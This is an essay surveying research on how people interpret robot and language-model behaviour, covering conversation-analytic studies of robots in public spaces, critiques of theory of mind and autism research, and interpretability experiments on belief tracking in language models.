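Suppose Ana puts her head round Ben's door at half past five and says, "Are you still working?" He could reply in at least three ways.

| Ben's reply | What he treats her words as | Ana accepts this | Ana corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, until about six." | A question | "OK, I'll leave the lights on." | "I meant, do you want to come for a drink?" |
| "No, I'm done. Where shall we go?" | An invitation | "The usual place?" | "Oh, I can't tonight. I just need to know who's locking up." |
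| "Sorry, I'll be out of here in a minute." | A complaint | "Thanks, we booked the room for five." | "No rush, I was only wondering." |

Uptake is how a person responding to an action treats it. Ben's uptake shows Ana how he has understood her, even though he never says "I take that as an invitation". She can then accept his reading or correct it, and if she carries on, his reading stands. Correcting it is one kind of repair, which is everything people do to notice and fix a misunderstanding.

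Analysts rely on the same evidence. They look at what Ben did next and how Ana responded, rather than guessing what she had in mind. They treat movement the same way. Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) point out in *Walking with Robots* that a movement can mean something different if it comes a second later, because it then follows another person's move instead of pre-empting it.

Ana's words have a range of possible meanings, which Jung calls their meaning potential, and how Ben takes them narrows that range. The range has limits, since Ben could not plausibly take her words as a pizza order.

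Jung describes the role of uptake in two ways that are easy to confuse. The strong claim is that what counts as a greeting or an invitation emerges from the sequence of actions and responses, and is not determined by a person's intent or by the form of the behaviour in its context. On this claim, Ana's words are not yet an invitation when she says them. The weak claim is that people will probably understand some behaviours in a certain way, but only the response can confirm it. Ana could then have meant one thing all along. A roboticist who uses inverse planning could accept the weak claim without giving up anything, since a probability below one already represents that doubt.

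### What a photocopier can detect

The early case involving machines is Lucy Suchman's 1987 work on people using copiers. Pelikan, Broth and Keevallik (2022) call it ground-breaking in *When a Robot Comes to Life* and say it influenced efforts to make machines more aware of context.

Suppose a copier has a help system that can detect an open lid, a page on the glass and a press of the start button, but cannot see or hear its users. Two people copy a page and find that the edge is missing, so they lift the lid, straighten the page and press start again. The machine would have detected the same events if they had moved on to a second page, so it treats this as the copying of a longer document and displays instructions for stapling one. The users assume the instructions are about the missing edge and try to follow them. The machine may then register whatever they do next as progress with the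 stapling.

The users knew what they were doing before the machine responded, so the example doesn't support the strong claim. The problem was that nobody corrected the machine's misunderstanding. If Ben had misunderstood Ana, she would have noticed and said so, but these users didn't realise that the new instructions reflected a misunderstanding, and the machine could not have heard them complain. A microphone might have helped, and that sort of remedy is consistent with the sufficiency assumption.

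### Movements that people take as answers

Robots in public places can detect far more than a copier can, but people still have to work out what the robots are doing. *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Fischer and Ju, 2025) describes two trash barrels on wheels that hidden operators steered by joystick for about ten hours among the café tables of Astor Place, a plaza in New York. The researchers identified 274 interactions on video and interviewed 65 people or groups.

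In one clip, a woman holds up some trash and asks a barrel whether she can put it in. The barrel moves towards her. "Is that a yes?" she says, and when it comes closer she decides that it is, throws the trash in and thanks it. The operator may have been answering her, since the operators had instructions to respond to people's requests. But some people asked a barrel a question and took its wobble for a yes when it had only rolled over bumpy ground. A girl who had just thrown something away asked "No?" because the barrel was slow to react, a delay Bu and colleagues put down to technical problems. When one barrel bumped the other to free it, another girl asked if they were fighting.

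For *Playing the Robot's Advocate*, Rudaz and Licoppe (2025) recorded 200 encounters with Pepper, the humanoid robot from the false-belief experiments, at a science museum in Paris. In one of them, a man asked what the name Pepper meant, and the robot explained. A girl called Emilie then laughed and jumped towards it, and Pepper said "Pardon?", which its software produces when it detects a sound but can't identify any words. Emilie protested that she hadn't said anything. The man and another companion told her that she hadn't introduced herself, and that it was her turn because the robot had. She told Pepper her name.

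Emilie had taken "Pardon?" in its usual sense, that Pepper hadn't caught what she said. Her companions turned it into a prompt for her name. They also turned Pepper's earlier answer to the man into an introduction.

How people understand an action can also change after they respond to it. In another encounter, Pepper told a man to say "stop dancing" if he wanted it to stop. He took this as advice and said it, but Pepper replied that it couldn't stop because it wasn't dancing. Everyone laughed, and one of his companions said the robot was trolling him, so what he had treated as advice became part of a joke.

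Emotional displays are similarly open to interpretation. Pelikan, Broth and Keevallik (2020), in *Are You Sad, Cozmo?*, studied how families at home responded to one happy and one sad animation by Cozmo, a palm-sized toy robot. Happy displays typically moved the interaction forward, while sad ones regularly made people reconsider what they had just done. People also found meanings in the displays beyond those the designers said they had intended, which gave them more ways to continue the interaction.

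However, people sometimes understood Cozmo exactly as its designers had hoped. Pelikan and colleagues (2022) analyse a minute of video from one of six Swedish families who kept the robot for a week or two. Cozmo has just scanned the face of a visitor called Niklas. It plays a sound, rolls towards him and says "Niklas", and he answers "yeah, hello". The researchers say that his answer helps to make Cozmo's behaviour a greeting. But Cozmo's software matches faces to names so that the robot can greet people. A defender of the sufficiency assumption can therefore say that Niklas recognised a greeting that was already there.

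### When a stop looks like giving way

Misreading a car is more serious than misreading a trash barrel. *The Halting Problem* (2023), by Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen, examined 18 hours of footage of self-driving cars from 70 YouTube videos, according to the University of Copenhagen (2023). The cars often stopped for no obvious reason, and other drivers couldn't tell whether they were giving way. In some cases a car seemed to be waiting for another driver but moved off just as that driver did. Both could then get stuck, with neither clearly going first.

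Brown (2024), in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, writes that road users combine movements to make and accept offers, make requests and show urgency. Sadigh and colleagues' car did something like this when it backed up at a four-way stop to get the other driver to go first. A car that stops because its software is uncertain isn't making an offer, but it can look as if it is. Stopping can also cause harm that has nothing to do with meaning, since a car can block a fire engine even if everyone understands why it stopped. Tandon and colleagues (2026) cite reports of stopped self-driving cars that obstructed traffic and interfered with emergency services.

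Brown, Pelikan and Broth found the halting problem again in six hours of video of two floor-cleaning robots at a large European airport. In one clip, a couple and a mother with a child are walking across a hall when a robot stops in front of them. If it had kept going, it would probably have been out of their way in time. They stop too, wait a few seconds and start to walk round it. The robot then moves into the mother's new path, and she has to pull her child along to get past.

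In another clip, a robot heads for the gap between the first and second people in a café queue. They move apart to let it through, but it stops and wiggles. The second person makes more room. The robot eventually turns away and goes round the queue on the other side, where the third person has to get out of its way. In both clips, the robot's stop seems to have left people unsure what it would do. They still adjusted to the robot, without it adjusting in return.

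A robot can look more capable than it is when people do all the adjusting. Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2023) filmed about 12 hours of delivery robots in Milton Keynes and Northampton for *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*. In one clip, a window cleaner sees a robot coming, stops work and makes room on the pavement. A person would normally hurry past, but the robot seems to slow down. The cleaner says "come on, then" and "hurry up", and gives it a small kick. Because the cleaner had made way, Pelikan and colleagues interpret the kick as hurrying the robot along, though in a photograph it would look like abuse. Elsewhere, a worker making a delivery to a restaurant pulls back a trolley and waits to put down a traffic cone until the robot has gone by. The robot's delivery record would presumably show that it got through, but not that people made way for it.

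### Does a response create meaning or reveal it?

A defender of theory of mind can say that a response reveals an intention that already existed. Ana knew what she meant by "Are you still working?", and Ben's reply showed her whether he had understood. When she corrected him with "I meant, do you want to come for a drink?", she reported something that was true before he spoke. Misunderstanding also implies that there was something to get wrong. Bu and colleagues say that the girl misunderstood when she thought the barrels were fighting, and Brown and colleagues say that the airport robot's stop was not a yield. Both statements describe what the robots were doing regardless of how anyone took it.

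A conversation analyst can answer that Ana's correction is another move in the conversation, which works only if Ben goes along with it. People also say "I was only joking" when they weren't. Pelikan and colleagues (2022) give the example of someone who closes one eye. If another person treats this as a wink, the first can claim it was a twitch, and the two then have to work out how to treat it.

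This is a good description of how people reach agreement, but it doesn't establish the strong claim. Pelikan and colleagues say their approach is generally agnostic about mental states and does not oppose the concept of intention. Because the approach sets aside whether the person meant to wink, it cannot show that this question has no answer.

Robots may seem to provide better evidence for the strong claim, because there is often no intention behind the robot's action for a response to reveal. Nobody meant the barrel's wobble as a yes, but the exchange went ahead as if somebody had. The defender can call this a mistake, like hearing one's name in the noise of a fan. That explanation fits Emilie's case less well, because she took part in a real lesson in manners, and it would still be one if she learned how Pepper's software works. But her companions' intentions can explain the lesson, since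 they did the prompting and used the robot's "Pardon?" as an occasion for it. Rudaz and Licoppe themselves describe the robot as a resource that people used for their own goals.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "meaning", which can refer to what a person was trying to do or to what the participants have jointly made of it. The strong claim, that an action's meaning is not settled until someone responds, is true of bets. If Ana says "Ten pounds says the boss is late", there is no bet until somebody takes it. The claim is much less plausible for invitations, because Ana has still invited someone even if her email goes to a spam folder.

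The strong claim also has a problem if it covers every action, because Ben's reply is an action too. If his reply has no meaning until Ana responds, it is hard to see how it could give meaning to her words, and her response would need a further reply in turn. Jung could say that people settle meaning well enough to continue and can reopen it later, as the man's companion did by calling Pepper's advice trolling. That is plausible, but it suggests that an action starts with some meaning and that responses make it more definite.

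The airport clip raises a further difficulty. The mother treated the robot's stop as a chance to go, but that did not make it one. Her safety depended on the robot's next move, and so on its software. Jung might reply that a single response isn't enough to settle the meaning of the stop, and that the robot also had to act accordingly. This would explain why the encounter went wrong, but the mother still needed to know the robot's next move in advance.

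### Would more context settle it?

Perhaps Ana's words seem open only because we are told so little about her. If she and Ben go for a drink every Friday and it is Friday, he will take them as an invitation. A defender of the sufficiency assumption can argue that most real cases come with enough context to settle the meaning.

Some of the best support for this comes from ethnomethodology itself. Brown and colleagues borrow the phrase "scenic intelligibility" for the way people can see at a glance what is going on in a place, such as that the people outside a toilet are waiting for someone. A queue is recognisable as a queue before anyone joins it. The cleaning robot could have avoided the queue at the café if it had recognised it as one. Brown, whose work has done much to publicise the halting problem, also describes traffic in a way that supports the defender's view. In Stockholm University's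 *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), he says that people drive slowly or quickly "to show our intentions".

Listeners also seem to feel that there is a right response to find. According to *Emotion Expression in HRI*, they are most aroused when a story is ambiguous and they don't know whether the teller expects a positive or a negative reaction. They would have less reason to worry if their reaction settled what kind of story it was.

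However, the relevant context can include far more than a robot's sensors could detect. At Astor Place, what people did with the barrels depended partly on who they thought had put them there and why. A French couple thought they were a prank and played along. One man kept asking passers-by who was responsible, then pulled a barrel over. Bu and colleagues assume that he associated it with surveillance, but they had no interview to confirm this.

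Jung goes further and says that no amount of context would settle the meaning of a behaviour. None of these studies tests that claim. Researchers could test it by showing observers clips that end just before the response, varying how much background the observers get, and measuring how well they predict what happens next.

The studies also can't show how often meaning is unclear, because the researchers chose clips that would be revealing. Brown and colleagues picked 40 noteworthy moments from their six hours and transcribed 22 shorter clips, and they say the robots moved without problems much of the time. Pelikan and colleagues found that people on the street mostly paid the delivery robots little attention. This method is meant for close analysis of a few cases, but it leaves open the defender's claim that context settles the meaning of most actions.

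It is also odd to use this research against passive observers, since the analysts are passive observers themselves for most of their work. They can understand the window cleaner's kick by replaying a video. For them, behaviour and context do contain the meaning, as long as the context includes what happened afterwards. The sufficiency assumption fails for an observer who has to decide before seeing what happens next, as a robot in a live encounter usually does. Ben, for example, has to answer Ana before he can see how she reacts.

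This is why the weak claim matters in practice, and the field studies support it well. Even an engineer who knew everything about the trash barrels could not have predicted from a wobble alone that someone would take it for a yes. Designers also don't need the strong claim to improve the airport robot. They can believe that its stop had a definite cause and still have it check, before it sets off again, whether the people in front of it have started to walk.

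## Does theory of mind build in one kind of mind as the norm?

A robot that checks how people respond to it still has to interpret their responses, and people don't all respond alike. Someone who looks at the floor may be listening closely. If the robot's designers assumed that attentive people make eye contact, it will classify this person as not listening and may start repeating itself. Elmadagli and Renoux argue that theory of mind encourages such mistakes. In their view, the concept developed around the claim that autistic people lack it, so robots built on it may treat one style of social behaviour as correct.

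### Why roboticists use the concept

The twelve papers that Elmadagli and Renoux sorted by motive divide evenly between collaboration and social intelligence.

| | Supporting collaboration | Giving robots social intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Six | Six |
| Typical argument | A robot should be able to tell a teammate that her plan won't work | A robot needs basic social skills for people to accept it |
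| What "theory of mind" refers to | Several useful abilities | A theory of how the human mind works, which the robot should copy |
| Elmadagli and Renoux's response | Keep the abilities and drop the term | Ask whose behaviour counts as socially intelligent |

Elmadagli and Renoux agree that robots need to track false beliefs and take other people's perspectives to collaborate. They point out that roboticists have built these abilities without mentioning theory of mind, and one of the two admits using the concept in earlier work. Their proposal would not change how a belief-tracking household robot works. They want roboticists to stop using theory of mind to justify such robots, and to stop assuming that a robot needs theory of mind to be socially intelligent.

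Their case is stronger against the social intelligence papers, which deal with questions such as how much eye contact a woman ought to make. That is not a question of fact, unlike whether she knows that her mug is in the dishwasher, which a robot can get right or wrong whatever her style of interacting.

### Autism and the tests

In 1985, Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith reported that autistic children tended to fail a false-belief task much like the one about Maxi. Baron-Cohen later claimed that everyone on the autistic spectrum is "mindblind". Elmadagli and Renoux call the reasoning circular because researchers define theory of mind by what autistic children supposedly lack, then treat the lack as proof that theory of mind exists. They also show how the idea spread to robotics, where one roboticist wrote that robots are "generally autistic" and set the goal of "curing robot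 Autism".

The charge of circularity only partly fits the history. Premack and Woodruff's chimpanzee study and Wimmer and Perner's study of children both predate 1985. Only four of the twelve robotics papers cite Baron-Cohen's work as background for the concept, while five cite Premack and Woodruff. But Scassellati's article is closely tied to autism research, since it borrowed its two main models from Leslie and Baron-Cohen.

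The truth of the claim about autistic people matters more than its origin. Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019) reviewed the evidence in *Empirical Failures of the Claim* and found problems with both the tests and the results.

One problem is that false-belief tests partly test language, because a child has to follow a story and answer a question about it. In one study, vocabulary accounted for nearly three-quarters of the variation in scores, and in others it predicted scores better than whether a child was autistic. Children who are deaf or have language impairments, Down syndrome or epilepsy are also more likely to fail. Elmadagli and Renoux write that deaf children whose parents are native signers develop typically on these tests, while those in hearing families without native signers show delays. Access to conversation therefore seems to matter. *The mentor-child paradigm for individuals with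 autism spectrum disorders* (2023) suggests that pragmatic factors may also have led researchers to underestimate autistic people. For example, a child might wonder why an adult is asking a question when the adult already knows the answer.

Baron-Cohen and colleagues tried to avoid the language problem by asking children to put four pictures in order. Autistic children did well when the pictures showed a rock rolling downhill. They scored about 1.7 standard deviations below typically developing children when the story depended on what somebody didn't know, such as when a boy took a girl's teddy bear while she was smelling a flower. Four other teams repeated the study, and the average difference in their results was 0.04.

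Scores on different tests of theory of mind also correlate weakly. In one test, people explain why characters in stories lie or joke. In another, they choose the emotion that matches a photograph of someone's eyes. Across 27 samples, the average correlation between the two was 0.09, so they can hardly both be good measures of a single ability.

This is strong evidence against the claims that all autistic people lack a theory of mind and that only autistic people do, but weaker evidence that they have no more difficulty than other people on average. When Gernsbacher and Yergeau pooled more than a dozen replications of the story test, autistic people scored 0.23 standard deviations lower. They count this as a failure to replicate, partly because their 99.9% confidence interval, from −0.48 to 0.02, just includes zero. The usual 95% interval would be about −0.38 to −0.08, which suggests a small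 but real difference. They also list 19 studies in which autistic people understood others well, but most of these concern goals and intentions, which are easier to infer than false beliefs.

LaCroix (2023), in *Autism and the Pseudoscience of Mind*, calls the research on theory of mind in autism pseudoscience. A published reply, *Do autistic people have degrees of disability in 'theory of mind'?*, objects that LaCroix ignores a "staggering number of meta-analyses" showing that autistic people have some degree of difficulty on average. An average difficulty is a much more modest claim than universal mindblindness, and Gernsbacher and Yergeau's review doesn't refute it. But if the tests mostly measure language, pooling forty years of results will give a precise estimate of a difference in language rather than in theory of mind.

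### Who misreads whom?

The tests measure how well autistic people understand others, who are usually not autistic. Milton (2012), who is autistic, argues in *On the Ontological Status of Autism* that the difficulty runs both ways, and calls this the "double empathy problem". When two people experience the world very differently, each struggles to understand the other, so the problem lies in their interaction rather than in either person. The autistic person is used to this breakdown, while the non-autistic person finds it unusual. Drawing on Garfinkel's ethnomethodology, Milton holds that the participants actively construct the subtext of a situation.

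Researchers have mostly tested this idea by asking people to interpret recordings. The possible explanations make different predictions.

| Explanation | Non-autistic viewers | Autistic viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic people are worse at reading minds | Read both groups equally well | Read both groups less well |
| The two groups are mismatched | Read non-autistic people better | Read autistic people better |
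| Autistic people are harder for everyone to read | Read non-autistic people better | Read non-autistic people better |

In *How easy is it to read the minds of people with Autism*, Sheppard, Pillai and colleagues (2016) secretly filmed 20 autistic and 20 non-autistic young men and boys as a researcher told them a joke, kept them waiting, described a series of mishaps or paid them compliments. Thirty non-autistic adults first watched videos of the researcher acting out all four situations. They then watched silent clips of the reactions, each about seven seconds long, and had to say which situation each person was reacting to. The adults did better with the non-autistic people in every situation except the joke.

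Other viewers rated the autistic and non-autistic people as equally expressive, except in response to compliments. A third set of viewers described the clips in their own words and mentioned thoughts and feelings more often for the autistic people. These viewers may have been mentalizing harder because the autistic people's reactions were harder to interpret.

Sheppard and colleagues acknowledge an important limitation of their experiment, which is that they knew what had happened to each person but not how the person felt about it. An autistic boy might have found the compliments embarrassing, and a viewer who correctly saw his embarrassment could still have chosen the wrong situation. In *Do you feel me?*, Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues (2024) asked about emotions directly and also found that people from the general population had more trouble following autistic narrators' emotions.

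Both results fit a mismatch, but they would also be expected if autistic people were harder for everyone to read. To tell these apart, researchers need autistic viewers as well. *Mutual (Mis)Understanding* reports a study in which 106 viewers, 55 of them autistic, watched conversations between an autistic and a non-autistic person and tried to infer what each was thinking. The researchers checked the answers against the thoughts that the people in the videos had reported. The autistic viewers were no better at reading autistic people, and were less accurate overall. This supports the older view that autistic people have more difficulty, at least when watching a recording.

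*Mindreading beliefs in same- and cross-neurotype interactions* (Sheppard, Webb and Wilkinson, 2023) reports a survey of 348 people in which autistic and non-autistic people both believed they were better at reading people in their own group. The paper also describes two earlier experiments in which autistic people showed no such advantage. Feeling at ease with someone may make them seem easier to understand than they are.

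Milton's claim is about people who are interacting with each other, and none of these viewers were. Crompton, Ropar and colleagues came closer to testing it in *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective*, in which 72 participants passed a story along chains, each person retelling it to the next. Chains that mixed autistic and non-autistic people lost more of the story than chains of either group alone.

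A larger replication did not find this. Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, tested 311 people at three sites. Participants passed on a fictional story and a factual passage in chains of six that were all autistic, all non-autistic or mixed. Mixed chains did no worse than the others. The results were more likely under a model that ignored the type of chain than under one that included it, by a factor of about eight for the fictional story and 125 for the factual passage. Autistic people also did not report better rapport with one another than people in mixed chains did. On a 500-point scale, the average rapport rating during retelling was about 33 points lower in autistic chains than in non-autistic chains, and about 36 points lower in mixed chains.

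Crompton and colleagues suggest that the greater variety of people in the new sample may have hidden the effect of a mismatch, or that autistic participants may have been working hard to fit in. Either could be true, but the simplest reading is that the original result doesn't generalise. The replication also fits poorly with the deficit account, because autistic chains passed on information about as well as non-autistic ones overall, although they lost details of the fictional story slightly faster. But retelling a story to someone who mostly listens requires little mindreading, so the experiment is not a strong test of either account.

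Evidence is still arriving on both sides. Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *When We Misread Autistic People* (2026) announces a study co-authored by Baron-Cohen and presents it as support for a mismatch. *The double empathy problem* (2024) argues that researchers define the idea poorly and confuse it with others, and advises against applying it in practice yet.

### What a robot learns from one group

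Viewers in Sheppard and colleagues' study knew the four possible situations, and in most of them both groups reacted equally expressively, yet the viewers still interpreted one group's reactions more accurately. This is a problem for the sufficiency assumption unless the observer already knows how the people being observed react. A robot would need that knowledge too, and it may have learned only how a different group reacts.

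The observer's own background can matter as well. Crompton and colleagues cite studies in which autistic observers predicted the movements of autistic people better than those of non-autistic people, while non-autistic observers showed the opposite pattern. This is better evidence of a mismatch than the work on thoughts and feelings, and many robots have to predict people's movements. None of these studies involved a robot, but they give a reason to expect that a robot trained on a single group's movements or interpretations will misread other people.

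Ordinary testing could miss the problem. Suppose a company wants its robot to recognise whether people are pleased with its help. It films 1,000 people, 20 of them autistic, and pays non-autistic annotators to label the reactions. The annotators are right about 80% of the non-autistic people and 60% of the autistic people. A robot that copies their labels perfectly will score 100% when tested against those labels, but it will be wrong about 40% of the autistic people. If the company instead tests the robot against what people said they felt, its overall accuracy will be 79.6%, and the company will notice the lower accuracy for autistic people only if it looks at the two groups separately.

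Hiring autistic annotators might not help much, since the autistic viewers in *Mutual (Mis)Understanding* were no better at reading autistic people than non-autistic viewers were. Asking the people in the videos how they felt would be a better way to get labels, although some people find their feelings hard to describe.

A robot can also misjudge someone because it starts with the wrong expectations. George Washington University's *GW Study Provides New Insights into How Autistic and Non-Autistic People Learn* describes research on how autistic and non-autistic adolescents infer other people's preferences, including which foods and activities they like. The two groups learned in similar ways, but *Unpredictable preferences, not flawed learning, drive social misunderstandings in autism* (Dolan, 2026) reports that autistic people's likes and dislikes were more varied and so could be harder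 to predict.

Suppose a robot assumes a 0.9 chance that a visitor wants tea and a 0.1 chance that he wants water. He glances at the tap, which he is three times as likely to do if he wants water as if he wants tea. The chance that he wants tea falls only to 0.75, so the robot brings tea. It has interpreted the glance correctly, but its prior comes from other people. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that designers have to supply some assumptions of this kind, and Elmadagli and Renoux in effect ask whose wants and habits the designers have in mind. The robot could keep inferring what the visitor wants and learn his preferences over several visits, or just ask him.

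The risk is greater when a robot learns what counts as good social behaviour. In *Non-autistic observers both detect and demonstrate the double empathy problem*, Jones, Botha and colleagues (2023) showed recorded conversations to 102 non-autistic students, who tended to rate non-autistic people and their conversations most favourably. In *Is There a Link Between Autistic People Being Perceived Unfavorably*, Alkhaldi, Sheppard and Mitchell (2019) found that viewers gave lower ratings to people who were harder to read, autistic or not. A robot trained on ratings like these could learn to treat someone who is hard to read as unfriendly.

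This could happen in a system with no representation of anyone's mind, because the bias would come from the ratings, so dropping the term "theory of mind" would not remove it. Some of Elmadagli and Renoux's other suggestions are more useful here, such as asking whose norms define an ability before building it into a robot, and considering whether a child who does badly on a task is unable to do it, uninterested, or refusing to take part.

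## Do language models show that robots can do without mental-state inference?

A language model can answer a sad message with sympathy, although nobody programmed it to work out how the sender feels. Jung uses such replies to argue against mental-state inference, because language models produce them by "merely predicting the most plausible next action". Similarly, Jung argues that somebody who says "thank you" after a kind gesture need not be expressing inner gratitude, since the situation makes those words the expected response. If so, a robot mainly needs to be good at predicting what usually comes next.

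Developers train language models to predict text, but that leaves open how the models do it. Suppose a model has to continue the sentence "Maxi comes home and looks for his chocolate in the". The best next word depends on where Maxi thinks the chocolate is. The model might find that word by imitating similar stories or by keeping track of what Maxi has seen. In the second case, it predicts by doing something close to mental-state inference.

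### A robot that plans its own nod

Jung's example from robotics is a system that Mahadevan, Chien and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Expressive Robot Behaviors using Large Language Models*, built with GPT-4. Their mobile robot could turn and tilt its head, drive around, speak and display patterns on a strip of lights. The system works out a gesture in four steps:

1. Somebody types an instruction, such as to acknowledge a passer-by without speaking. The model describes how a person would do it, perhaps with eye contact and a nod, and gives a reason, such as that this is polite.
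2. The model translates the description into things the robot can do. The robot might turn its head towards the person and show a light pattern in place of a smile.
3. The model writes code that carries out this plan.
4. If the user wants a change, such as an earlier nod, the model revises the plan or the code.

Mahadevan and colleagues compared the results with gestures by a professional animator. They recruited 30 people for one online survey and 24 for another. Participants watched clips of ten behaviours and rated how well they understood each one and how competent the robot seemed. The table lists a behaviour as better or worse if its ratings differed significantly on at least one of three questions.

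| Generated behaviours compared with the animator's | Better | Worse | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey, without user feedback | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| First survey, with user feedback | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Second survey, without user feedback | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Second survey, with user feedback | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The system did well for one that needed no special training data, but people had chosen the best of five or ten generated versions of each behaviour before the surveys. Mahadevan and colleagues also tested whether any behaviours were close enough to count as equivalent. None were, so the last column does not show that the model matched the animator. On a simulated four-legged robot, all five attempts at approaching a person broke a social norm, and in some the robot headed for the exact spot where the person was standing.

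These surveys are better evidence about expression than about understanding. One sample instruction reads "A person walking by waves at you", so its writer had already recognised the wave and decided whom it was for, which was the hard part in the hallway. The behaviours also lasted a single turn, and the robot never had to deal with an unexpected reply.

Jung accepts part of this, calling the approach "not truly participatory" because it still interprets the situation from outside. Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026) go further in *Incorporating Machine-Others*, arguing that conversations with language models cannot strictly be participatory sense-making, which needs two autonomous participants. A language model depends on people for its existence and has no norms of its own. The same is true of today's robots, since people build, power and repair them. If the autonomy requirement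 is strict, it excludes the robots Jung hopes for as well as language models.

### Looking for beliefs inside the model

A language model processes text by computing large sets of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to extract information from them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment on two small models in which probes could separately identify what a character believed and what the reader knew to be true. But a probe may find information that the model never uses. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to alter the activations and check whether the model's answer changes as expected.

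In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied how three open models, mainly Llama-3-70B, track characters' beliefs. In a typical story, Bob fills a jar with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model must then say what one of them believes a container holds. If Bob cannot see what Carla is doing, the right answer for what he believes the cup holds is "unknown".

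Prakash and colleagues proposed that the model labels each character, container and drink as first or second in the story and stores the labels that belong together in one place. When a question mentions Carla and the cup, the model uses their labels to find the label "second drink", which it then uses to fetch the word "coffee".

They tested this by copying activations from one story into another. Suppose that in another story Carla fills her cup with tea before Bob fills his jar. Asked what Carla believes is in the cup, the model should arrive at the label "first drink" and then at the word "tea". The researchers copied activations from this story into the model while it was answering the same question about the original one:

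- When they copied activations from the model's last layers, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea", as though they had copied the word itself.
- When they copied activations from somewhat earlier layers, the answer changed to "beer".

Beer is the wrong answer in both stories, but it is the first drink in the original. This is hard to explain unless the copied activations carried the label "first drink". The effect was consistent across 80 pairs of stories.

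The researchers also changed the model's representation of who could see whom. They copied activations from a story where one character could see the other into a story where the character couldn't, and the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink. The model was therefore using what a character could see to determine what the character believed, much as Kolb and colleagues' household robot did with its map.

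The stories were very simple, with two characters and a sentence stating outright whether one could see the other. Prakash and colleagues asked about beliefs directly and analysed only stories for which the model had answered correctly.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, studied whether language models handle beliefs differently from other contexts. They gave three small open models sentences such as "In reality, the cup is blue" and a second sentence giving the cup another colour in a painting, in a film, in the past or in somebody's belief. They found a small part of the activations that controlled which colour the model output for one kind of context, then tested whether it also did so for the others. It largely did, and the results for belief were similar to those for the other contexts.

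These models evidently distinguish what Alice believes from what is true, but they do so using much the same mechanisms that distinguish a cup in a painting from a real one. That counts against a dedicated theory-of-mind module, but people could also track beliefs with general-purpose mechanisms. A bigger limitation is that the sentences stated what Alice believed, so the model had nothing to infer. The experiments by Prakash and colleagues come closer to testing inference, because the model had to work out a character's belief from what the character could see.

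### What this does to the argument

At least for simple stories, language models do the inference internally. No designer wrote a variable for a character's belief, but training produced something that works in a similar way. The fact that a language model only predicts text is therefore a poor reason to think that it manages without mental-state inference.

Jung could reply that labels linking Carla, a cup and coffee are only records, not inferences about mental states. The labels resemble the registrations that Apperly and Butterfill attribute to infants, and researchers disagree about whether tracking registrations counts as theory of mind. If it doesn't, many of the robots that Jung criticises for mentalizing aren't mentalizing either.

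A better reply is that a model can use an inference without needing it. Nobody has shown that a model uses such labels to select a robot's response to a wave, and recognizing a familiar pattern may be enough for that. Researchers could test this by disabling the labels in a model that controls a robot and checking which of the robot's social responses get worse. If the robot still waved back but could no longer help somebody with a misplaced mug, Jung would be right about greetings but wrong about that kind of help.

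Language models also learn from text whose writers were often thinking about what their readers knew or how a character felt. A model could reproduce the results of that thinking without doing the thinking itself. Its success would then show that a machine can rely on other people's mentalizing, which is a weaker conclusion than that social life requires no mentalizing.

### Tests that small changes could break

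If models track beliefs, they should still answer correctly when a story changes slightly, but early ones often failed to. Ullman showed in 2023 that GPT-3.5 could pass a standard false-belief task and then fail when a small change removed the false belief. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 solved about as many newly written false-belief tasks as six-year-old children do.

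Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, found the same weakness in questions about robots. They tested whether a robot could use a language model to predict how people would see its behaviour. In one of their 20 situations, a robot has to take a block to a place on its left or right. It picks up the block and steps left. They ask the model whether an observer would find this legible, and the correct answer is yes.

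GPT-4's answers to the basic questions were close to those of 100 people. The researchers then added that the observer could not see the robot, which made "can't say" the right answer, and GPT-4 got only one of the 20 situations right. When 20 people watched a blurred video of the robot with the block, 75% correctly chose "can't say". A version of GPT-4 that could process images reported that it could not see the robot in the blurred video, but still gave the wrong answer about legibility.

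Verma and colleagues concluded that language models lack theory of mind. Their results show that GPT-4 in 2023 was not a reliable substitute for a human observer, but models have improved a great deal since then. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that leading models now match people on many theory-of-mind tests.

### Answering questions about a partner and adapting to one

A robot in a kitchen has to act suitably, but it seldom has to answer questions about what somebody believes. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the ability to predict others "literal" theory of mind and the ability to adapt to them "functional" theory of mind. They showed that language models can have one without the other, although testers assume that in people the two occur together.

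Their clearest example is 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who always makes the same move. A win scores 1 point, a draw 0, and a loss −1, so perfect play averages 1 point per round and random play about 0.

| Player | Correct predictions of the opponent's move | Points lost per round compared with perfect play |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 97% | 0.97 |
| Simple learning program | 97% | 0.08 |
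| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 64% | 0.07 |

Llama-2 could predict that the opponent would play rock again, but it still chose its own moves more or less at random. If it had always played the move that beat the one it predicted, it would have lost only about 0.05 points per round. A newer model, Llama-3 70B, did better but still lost 0.24 points per round when the researchers told it the opponent's next move in advance.

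DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, showed the opposite pattern, playing almost perfectly but predicting poorly. It may have used predictions while playing that it failed to report when asked separately, so a model that wrongly answers a question about its partner may still have a usable estimate of that partner. But R1 did badly against an opponent whose moves depended on R1's.

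The simple learning program supports Jung's case because it adapted well by keeping a table of moves and results, with no representation of beliefs or desires. But predicting an opponent who always plays rock hardly requires inferring mental states, whereas the right way to help someone looking for a mug in the wrong cupboard depends on what that person believes.

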